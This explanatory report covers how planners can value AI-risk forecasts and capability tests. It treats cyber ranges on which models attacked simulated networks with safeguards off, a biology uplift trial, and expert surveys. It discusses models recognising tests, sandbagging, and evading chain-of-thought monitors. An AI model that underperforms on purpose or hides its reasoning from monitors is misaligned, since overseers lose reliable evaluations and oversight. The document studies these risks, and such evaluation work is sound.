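The NCSC used its strongest language for statements that were unlikely to fail. Its assessment is correct if AI makes any part of an attack more efficient, but that tells a hospital little about what to buy. The January 2024 prediction about volume is hard to score. The NCSC wrote that rising volume, complexity and impact would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI well, but incidents rise and fall for many reasons, and the number of the most serious ones fell in a year when the models improved quickly. Software makers issued fixes at record rates after the Five Eyes leaders' warning in June 2026,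 but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. The rise that the NCSC described in November had only just begun.

The NCSC's "unlikely" in May 2025 meant a probability of 25% to 35%, so a single surprise doesn't prove it wrong. Nor has anyone shown that criminals have carried out such an attack. But the assessment also stated without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", and the December 2026 tests cast serious doubt on that. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, the NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier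 probably out of date, which would include its own May 2025 assessment.

The November 2026 forecast about ransomware will also be hard to score unless somebody defines "AI-powered malware". Later that month, an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions cut millions of benefit claimants off from many online services for days. The government has not said who was behind it. If investigators find that the attackers wrote ransomware with a chatbot's help, some people will say the forecast came true within weeks, and others will say it didn't because the malware itself contained no AI.

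Summaries can change the probability in a careful forecast. The NCSC wrote that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in such an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, said it "will likely be used". On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80% to 90% and "likely" means 55% to 75%. A reader considering a purchase that makes sense only above 78% would therefore have reason to buy based on the original wording but not on the summary.

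### When an error matters

The usual scores for forecasts treat errors of the same size alike, but a planner loses only from errors that lead to the wrong purchase. In the two-threat example, the planner switches from hardening to the vaccine against A when the probability of A passes two thirds. If a forecaster says 95% when the evidence supports only 70%, the planner buys the vaccine, which is still the best choice at 70%, so the 25-point error does not increase the expected loss. If the forecaster says 75% when the evidence supports 50%, the planner also buys the vaccine, but the expected loss is 55 instead of the 40 from hardening, so an error of the same size adds 15.

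In general, when a forecast wrongly sends the planner over the threshold, the loss is 90 times the distance between the correct probability and two thirds. If the forecaster says 69% and the correct figure is 64%, the loss is only 2.4. Small errors near the threshold easily change the decision, but they do little harm because the two choices are almost equally good there. Large errors that cross the threshold are the greater concern.

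Errors about dates work in a similar way. Suppose someone forecasts at the start of 2025 that AI will be able to break into a typical hospital network without help by the start of 2029, but AI gains this ability two years earlier. A hospital group wants to finish its defences in time without spending the money sooner than it must.

- If replacing its old equipment takes five years, the group should start at once whether the date is 2027 or 2029. The error changes nothing.
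- If the work takes two years, the group starts in 2027 and finishes in 2029, two years too late.
- If the work takes a month, the group can wait until tests show that the models are close, so it hardly needs the forecast.

The two-year error therefore does the most harm to work of medium length, and little to work that is worth doing anyway. The May 2025 assessment warned that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. An organisation that responded by updating faster made the right choice, even if the assessment expected automation to arrive too late. When the NCSC's Peter Haigh responded to the December 2026 tests, he recommended fewer connections to the internet, faster fixes, stronger logins and tested backups. He acknowledged that this advice was not new, but said it was now more urgent.

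A correct forecast of capability can also lead to bad spending. Suppose a bank had predicted in 2025 exactly how good AI would become at finding unknown flaws, and had spent its security budget on detecting attacks that used them. The AI agents that the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026 mostly tried default or leaked passwords. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most of them also got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. The bank would have prepared for the wrong kind of attack despite its accurate forecast.

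Forecasts may also arrive too late to affect the budget. The British government announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" on 24 October 2026, ten days before the NCSC published its forecast for 2028. The published forecast cannot have prompted that decision, though ministers may have seen a draft.

### Too unreliable to plan on?

Sarma and colleagues' review contains plenty of evidence against planning around AI forecasts. Language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. In a large survey, the median expert's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two events sound similar, but their dates are 69 years apart, and rewording a question about the same event can shift the answer by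 10 to 15 years. Researchers with similar training in the same organisation often disagree greatly, even when they look at the same data. These forecasts vary too much for a planner to use them to choose between specific defences, such as two vaccines.

The other view is that changes in the forecasts are informative even if the dates aren't. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this agreement between independent methods makes the shift stronger evidence. Forecasters who used all the available evidence would revise their dates both earlier and later, because their forecasts would already include any revision they could foresee. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters adjust too slowly. If so, planners should expect the next revision to be earlier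 too, and plan for somewhat earlier dates than the current ones.

However, the methods are less independent than they look. The people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build the models see the same product launches and the same METR chart, so they may agree partly because the same events surprised them all. *AI 2027* also shows that a forecaster who leans towards early dates can overshoot. The shift is good evidence that planners should prepare sooner but weak evidence about which threat to prepare for, so it supports starting slow, broad work early more than it supports committing to a tailored defence.

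Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and agreeing in advance on observable events that would prompt a review of the plan, such as AI becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks unaided. In November 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of one working week. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach four weeks around the end of June 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as in METR's first trend, it will take until January 2028. The difference affects when an organisation that needs nine months to prepare has to start, but one that needs two years should start now on either estimate.

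## How much does a capability evaluation tell a planner about a real threat?

An organisation that has agreed to act when AI reaches some level of ability will usually use a capability evaluation to find out when that happens. But a planner wants to know whether somebody could use the model to do serious harm, and a test result is only evidence about that. Bayes' rule shows how to work out how strong the evidence is.

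### How strong is a test result?

Suppose testers give a model a task related to hacking or biology. The model passes if it completes the task, so a pass is bad news for defenders. The result matters only to the extent that dangerous models pass more often than harmless ones. As a made-up example, say a dangerous model passes 90% of the time and a harmless one 50%, and the planner puts the chance that this model is dangerous at 20% before the test.

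Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 18 of them pass. The other 80 are harmless and 40 of them pass. So 18 of the 58 passes come from dangerous models, and passing raises the probability of danger from 20% to 31%. Of the 42 models that fail, only 2 are dangerous, so failing lowers the probability to about 5%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

Odds of danger after the result = odds before × (chance of this result if dangerous ÷ chance of this result if harmless)

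The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. A pass has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so it nearly doubles the odds. A fail has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so it cuts them to a fifth. An easy test is therefore informative mainly when a model fails it.

AI companies often use capability tests to rule out danger. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cyber security. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's statement meant that the tests had not reassured the company, which is a weaker finding than that the model had the ability.

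A hard test has the opposite strengths. Suppose only 40% of dangerous models can pass it, but just 2% of harmless ones can.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Hard | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

Which test is more useful depends on what protection costs. Suppose a dangerous AI model would cause an unprotected organisation a loss of 100 and, as in the cost-loss model, protection prevents the whole loss.

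| Cost of protection | Best choice without a test | Value of the easy test | Value of the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Protect | 2.2 | 0 |
| 25 | Don't protect | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 50 | Don't protect | 0 | 3.2 |

When protection costs 10, the planner buys it unless the probability of danger is below 10%. Failing the hard test leaves the probability at 13%, so only the easy test can lead the planner to skip protection. When protection costs 50, passing the easy test raises the probability only to 31%, which is too low to justify buying it, so only the hard test can change the decision.

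### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI says that one of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

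AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. A model could therefore pass even if it had no chance against a well-defended network, so the result was weak evidence about such networks.

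The failures were hard to interpret too. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test gave almost no information about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, so the April failure was no longer a reason for reassurance.

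### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for attackers to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

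AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, two of which solved Zero Energy. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
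| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

The test clearly separated the older model from the newer ones, while The Last Ones could no longer separate the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. With 95% confidence, its success rate on this network is above about 78%.

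But the twelve runs all took place on the same network, so anything that made Zero Energy unusually easy helped the model in every run. For a planner worried about hospitals, the twelve passes together are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one. If the planner treated the passes as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the estimated probability of danger would rise from 20% to more than 99%.

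Several things did make it easier. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one of the security features of Windows, which did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users, old equipment or cloud services, which most organisations rely on.
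- The goal was narrow: control of the machines in one part of the network.
- A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

Other conditions made the tests harder. AISI ran them without internet access, and it says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do in a network like this one, but they might do worse against a real company, where a security team might notice them in the first hour.

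### From the simulated network to a real one

The same result can be strong evidence for one organisation and weak evidence for another. A hospital group with nobody watching its network at night resembles Zero Energy in that respect. A model that could not break into such a hospital would probably have struggled in the simulation too, so a pass has a high likelihood ratio for the hospital group. A pass is weaker evidence for a bank with a round-the-clock security team, because the simulation had no such team and a model that the bank's team would catch every time could still have passed.

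Peter Haigh of the NCSC makes a similar distinction. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, but he does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports this distinction. It concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not carry out successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Zero Energy was supposed to be hardened, so the two findings conflict unless "hardened" means different things in the two cases, which it probably does. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking simulated networks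 (100% against 94%) and at finding and using flaws (100% against 85%), but hardly better at evasion (52% against 51%). Evasion presumably means escaping detection, which Zero Energy hardly tested and which attackers need most where people are watching.

The low cost matters even if the models usually fail against real networks. If an attempt costs $168 and only one in 50 succeeds, each success costs about $8,400, which a criminal gang could easily recover from one ransom. This calculation doesn't include the difficulty of obtaining such a model without its safeguards, which is probably the larger obstacle for now.

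### Novices in a laboratory

Hacking is convenient to evaluate because it already happens on computers. Laboratory work is physical, and most tests of AI and biology consist of written questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the laboratory work itself.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. In the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and the judges did not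 know who had used AI.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models gave no visible advantage, but the numbers are very small. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 of the 77 would have done so, and the trial is strong evidence against an effect of that size. If it had made them one and a half times as likely, only about eight would have finished, which is too close to four for the trial to exclude a modest effect.

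The team afterwards fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier.

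The conversation records suggest why the effect was not larger. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another task the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right items. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The models that participants used came from families that already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues point out that standard tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test cover facts and short tasks on a screen. The tests do not measure manual skill, or whether a beginner knows what to ask. A model can therefore do very well on them while adding little to what a novice achieves in eight weeks. Earlier studies could not settle how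 much models help novices with laboratory work, since most looked at planning on paper, and the few in real laboratories were brief or had at most ten participants.

The trial has its own limits as evidence about attackers. It tested beginners, and a trained biologist might get better answers from the same models or need them less. It also measured how often people succeed once they try, not how many would try. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 and doubles the number of attempts, it multiplies the expected number of successes by 2.8. The models date from mid-2025, so a health ministry that relies on the trial in late 2026 has to guess how much better current ones would do.

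### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the *evaluation gap* as the failure of a model's performance in pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. Tests can overstate or understate the danger. Written biology tests suggested more danger than the laboratory trial found, while AISI's April results for Cooling Tower suggested less danger than a later version of the same model showed.

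The next table shows how common errors affect the easy test, again starting from a 20% probability of danger. The pass rates are made up.

| Condition of the test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Dangerous models underperform | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Harmless models pass too easily | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
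| Nearly every model passes | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |

**Weak elicitation.** *Elicitation* means getting a model to show the best it can do, through good prompts, suitable tools and a large enough budget. If testers do this badly, some dangerous models will fail the test, and a fail then lowers the probability of danger only to 17% instead of 5%. The token limit on The Last Ones is a 2026 example. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the poor elicitation came from the users. Their clumsy prompts belong in a realistic test if the planner is worried about beginners, but they make the model look too safe if the worry is a well-funded group with experts.

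**Evaluation awareness.** A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The most worrying possibility is *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, acknowledges that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such awareness is hard to detect. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls reasoning about how the company grades or monitors the model "metagaming", and explains that it measures only what the model puts into words in its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a problem. The figures would miss a model that reasoned this way without writing it down. The later system card also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of these notes in some tests.

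Awareness alone does not prove that a model is holding back. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than before on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and thezvi wondered about sandbagging, though more from a general worry than because of the scores. Nobody can tell from the scores, because a model that can't do a task gets the same result as one that won't. Sandbagging mainly casts doubt on failed tests, since a model can't fake success at something beyond its ability. It can still succeed by using a loophole, though, and the misconfigured router in Zero Energy may have been one.

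Models that can tell they are being tested may fail on purpose. This matters most for easy tests, where failure is the informative result. If companies report reassuring failures from models that are increasingly aware of being tested, planners should give those failures less weight each year, even if the tests have not changed.

**Contaminated and saturated tests.** A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, so that the model can pass from memory. A test is saturated when the best models all score close to 100%, so their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. On a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, the model scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination probably explains part of the difference, because people had probably published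 more about the older flaws before OpenAI trained the model. The newer flaws may also be harder. A planner who saw only the 100% would overestimate how well the model handles new flaws.

Saturation is less misleading than contamination, but it makes a test nearly useless. In the last row of the table, a fail is as informative as it was in the original test, but only about 4 models in 100 fail, so the planner almost always learns nothing. The remedy is harder tests, which take time to build. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop showing differences between the best models. It then took five months to build a range that distinguished the Astra models from an older one, but that range can't distinguish a future model from GPT-6.2 Astra, except by speed and cost.

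A real attacker has to get access to the model, choose a target, avoid detection and profit from the result. Most evaluations leave out some or all of these steps, so a model that would achieve little in practice can still pass. When the 2025 trial added another obstacle, physical work by inexperienced people, much of the apparent danger disappeared. No public test of the Astra models has yet added a defending team. According to Mathur, AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The outside start would at least show whether the models can get into the network.

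### What a control group adds

Much of the laboratory trial's strength comes from its comparison group of 76 people who worked without AI. More than half of them grew cells using only the internet. A study of the AI group alone would have reported that 69% of beginners succeeded with AI's help, and a reader could easily have credited AI with all of that success. The *uplift*, or difference in success rate between the two groups, was about 14 percentage points.

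Zero Energy has no such comparison. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, or how a skilled human team would do on the same network. If such a team could also break in within a couple of days, the new threat would come from attackers who couldn't hire one, or who want to attack hundreds of targets at once. The money should then go to the many organisations with weak basic security. If the team would fail, even well-protected organisations that have held off human attackers so far would have reason to worry, and the money should go to the few with the best security.

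### How long does a result last?

An evaluation tests one version of one model, with particular tools and a particular budget. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve Zero Energy at all, but that result doesn't show what attackers could do with a newer model. A pass stays relevant for longer than a failure, because later models are unlikely to lose the ability, while a failure can become irrelevant with the next release.

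Evaluations with the safeguards off also help planners look ahead. Few criminals can use GPT-6 Astra without safeguards today, but Haigh cites AISI reporting that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expects open models with comparable cyber ability during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would put a comparable open model between January and March 2027. A hospital group that read the December results and needed nine months to replace its old equipment would finish in September 2027, at least six months after such a model might be free to download.

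## How do people estimate the value of information about AI risks in practice?

Most of the calculations so far have used made-up probabilities. A planner with a real budget needs better ones, but there is no past record of AI-caused catastrophes to base them on, so researchers ask experts and practised forecasters for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried several ways of doing this.

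### Finding questions worth asking

People on public forecasting platforms can usually choose which questions to answer, and the popular questions may provide little information about the risks that matter most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change it substantially.

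The team turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for settling the answer. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or restrict people in one of several similar ways.

The team then scored questions by how far the answer would move a forecast of extinction, averaged over the possible answers. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, and thinks that a certain event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the figure to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the figure must fall to about 0.56%, because today's 1% has to equal the average of the two later figures. Write U for extinction and c for the event. The average movement is then:

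Movement = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. The score is the movement as a percentage of the maximum, which would come from a question whose answer settled the matter. In the example, the movement is 0.0052 and the maximum is 0.056, so the question scores about 9%. An event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would raise the probability of extinction to 50% scores only about 3%, because it will almost certainly not happen.

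Eight superforecasters scored how informative some of the interview questions were, along with ten of the most popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The best interview question, on whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective, scored 6.3%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in 40). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

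With eight scorers, one person can change the result. The scorers disagreed greatly about each question. For every question, at least one of them learned little or nothing, and many of the highest averages depended on one person's strong opinion. The same eight people had also helped choose the interview questions, by judging each in about a minute, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. This difference probably explains some of the ninefold gap, though McCaslin and colleagues found that the quick judgements predicted the later scores only weakly.

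The eight scorers were also sceptics, who put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average. A separate group of 11 experts worried about AI put it at about 17%. They learned more from questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had made AI do what people intend. The most informative question therefore depends on who will use the answer.

### Moving a belief and changing a purchase

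The Institute's "value of information" score measures how much of a planner's uncertainty a forecast removes, which is different from how much it reduces expected loss. In the two-threat example, the 70% accurate forecast removes about 12% of the uncertainty for a planner who starts at 60% for A and about 9% for one who starts at 90%, so it scores nearly as well for the second planner. But it reduces the first planner's expected loss by 5.4 and doesn't help the second, who would buy the vaccine against A whatever the forecast.

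The score also doesn't depend on how early the answer arrives. Forecasters should certainly worry more if AI has already killed large numbers of people and governments have responded badly, but a planner who waited for that signal would have missed the best time to prepare. A less informative question may be worth more if somebody can answer it next year.

McCaslin and colleagues describe informative questions as the start of a longer cycle, in which researchers also ask forecasters which policies would reduce the risk and what those policies would cost, and then ask policymakers whether the answers help. The method takes a lot of resources, so they suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

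### What would safeguards against an epidemic be worth?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, comes closer to informing a spending decision, because it covered safeguards as well as risks. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. The table gives the median expert's answers.

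| Assumption | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

In this package of safeguards, AI companies keep their leading models' parameters private and protect the models against *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The law also requires sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

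A planner can turn these answers into a rough value for the safeguards, which cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% reduction. The planner could assume that the safeguards remove the same share of the risk whatever AI can do, and that each epidemic causes 100,000 deaths, the smallest number that qualifies.

- Without the new capability, the expected deaths are 0.3% × 100,000 = 300 a year, and the safeguards avert about 200.
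- With the capability, the expected deaths are 1.5% × 100,000 = 1,500 a year, and the safeguards avert about 1,020.

To compare these figures with a cost, the planner needs a dollar value for each death averted. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which converts AI test results into risk estimates, equates 10,000 expected deaths with $120 billion in damage, or $12 million per death. At that rate, the safeguards are worth about $2.4 billion a year without the capability and $12.2 billion a year with it.

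A test that shows whether the capability exists is worth paying for only if the safeguards cost between $2.4 billion and $12.2 billion. Below that range, the planner should buy them whatever the test shows, and above it, the planner should not buy them even if the capability exists. The next table uses made-up costs. It assumes that the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability exists and can buy a test that is always right.

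| Yearly cost of the safeguards | Best choice without the test | Yearly value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Buy | 0 |
| $5 billion | Buy | $1.3 billion |
| $9 billion | Don't buy | $1.6 billion |
| $15 billion | Don't buy | 0 |

When the safeguards cost $5 billion, the test is valuable because it lets the planner save that money if the capability turns out to be missing. When they cost $9 billion, the test leads the planner to buy safeguards that would otherwise have seemed too expensive.

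The assumption that safeguards always remove 68% of the risk is doubtful. The 0.3% baseline presumably includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI. Safeguards on AI models do nothing about either, although checks on DNA orders might stop some attacks. If the safeguards removed only the risk that AI has added, they would be worth nothing without the capability and about $12.9 billion with it. With safeguards that cost $5 billion, the value of the test would then rise from $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion, because the planner would avoid buying safeguards that turned out to be useless.

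The size of the epidemic matters even more. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and did well in a study of the other steps of an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report estimates that this increase would cause about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about two million deaths per epidemic. With two million deaths instead of 100,000, every value in the calculation is 20 times as large, and the safeguards are worth about $49 billion a year even if the AI lacks the capability. Any package that costs less than that is worth buying at once, so the test has no value. A planner who wants to improve this decision might learn more from studying how large such epidemics would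 be than from running another test of an AI model.

### A condition that had already come true

The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with 57 expert virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's model o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists on it. Most people in the survey had not expected this until after 2030. The Institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability it had asked about, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

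This is another case of forecasters expecting progress too late. If the safeguards cost $5 billion a year, a planner who trusted the forecast dates would have assumed that the capability didn't exist and would not have adopted them. Using the first set of figures above, learning that the capability did exist would have been worth about $7 billion a year.

That figure depends on whether AI's success on a written test multiplies the risk of an epidemic by five, which the next study gives some reason to doubt.

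### Forecasting the laboratory trial

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, asked the Institute to collect forecasts of the result before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share of novices who would complete all three central tasks.

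| Group | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone in the survey | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents expected AI to help considerably, but it didn't. The virologists made the largest errors, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Their errors arose mainly because they expected far more beginners to succeed even without AI, and they may have forgotten how hard the work is for a newcomer. Forecasters who usually underestimate AI's progress on tests overestimated its usefulness in the laboratory, so a planner can't correct for their errors by assuming that AI will always do better than they predict.

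The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Before the trial's results came out, the median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

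The respondents' estimates also converged. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and Parry and colleagues report a much narrower range in the second. They suggest that the trial's result and the sight of other people's forecasts both contributed. The cause matters to a planner because people who converge after seeing the same new evidence have probably become more accurate, whereas seeing each other's answers may only have made them more alike. To separate the two effects, the Institute would have needed a group that saw the trial's results but not the other forecasts.

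These answers also cast doubt on the earlier survey. The median expert there estimated a 1.5% risk if AI matched top virologists on the test, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. By the time of the trial, AI had matched the virologists, yet the median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The two surveys drew on different groups, and some respondents may not have heard about o3's result. But the later question covered a wider range of disasters, which should have raised the estimates. People asked to imagine a dramatic result may overstate how much it would change their minds. If so, the true gap between the two levels of risk is smaller than the survey implies, and so is the value of a test that distinguishes them.

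### Could the trial have changed any spending?

The next table uses the same rough calculation to show how the changes in these estimates affect a budget. It again assumes that safeguards remove 68% of the risk, an outbreak kills 100,000 people, and each death averted is worth $12 million.

| Yearly risk | Where the estimate comes from | Yearly value of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Lower quartile before the results | $0.04 billion |
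| 0.2% | Median after the results | $1.6 billion |
| 0.3% | Median before the results | $2.4 billion |
| 0.7% | Median if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without | $5.7 billion |
| 1% | Upper quartile before the results | $8.2 billion |
| 1.3% | Median if a later trial found that half of novices succeeded | $10.6 billion |

The actual result moved the median value from $2.4 billion to $1.6 billion. It would have changed a decision about buying the safeguards only if they cost between those amounts.

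However, the planner has to decide whether to pay for a trial before knowing the result. Suppose the safeguards cost $4 billion a year. They aren't worth buying at the median estimate, but if a trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, buying them would bring a net gain of $1.7 billion a year. If the planner gives that result a 10% chance, the trial is worth $170 million a year, far more than a trial with 153 participants is likely to cost. The respondents thought a large effect unlikely in the near future. Their median forecast after learning the 2025 results was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

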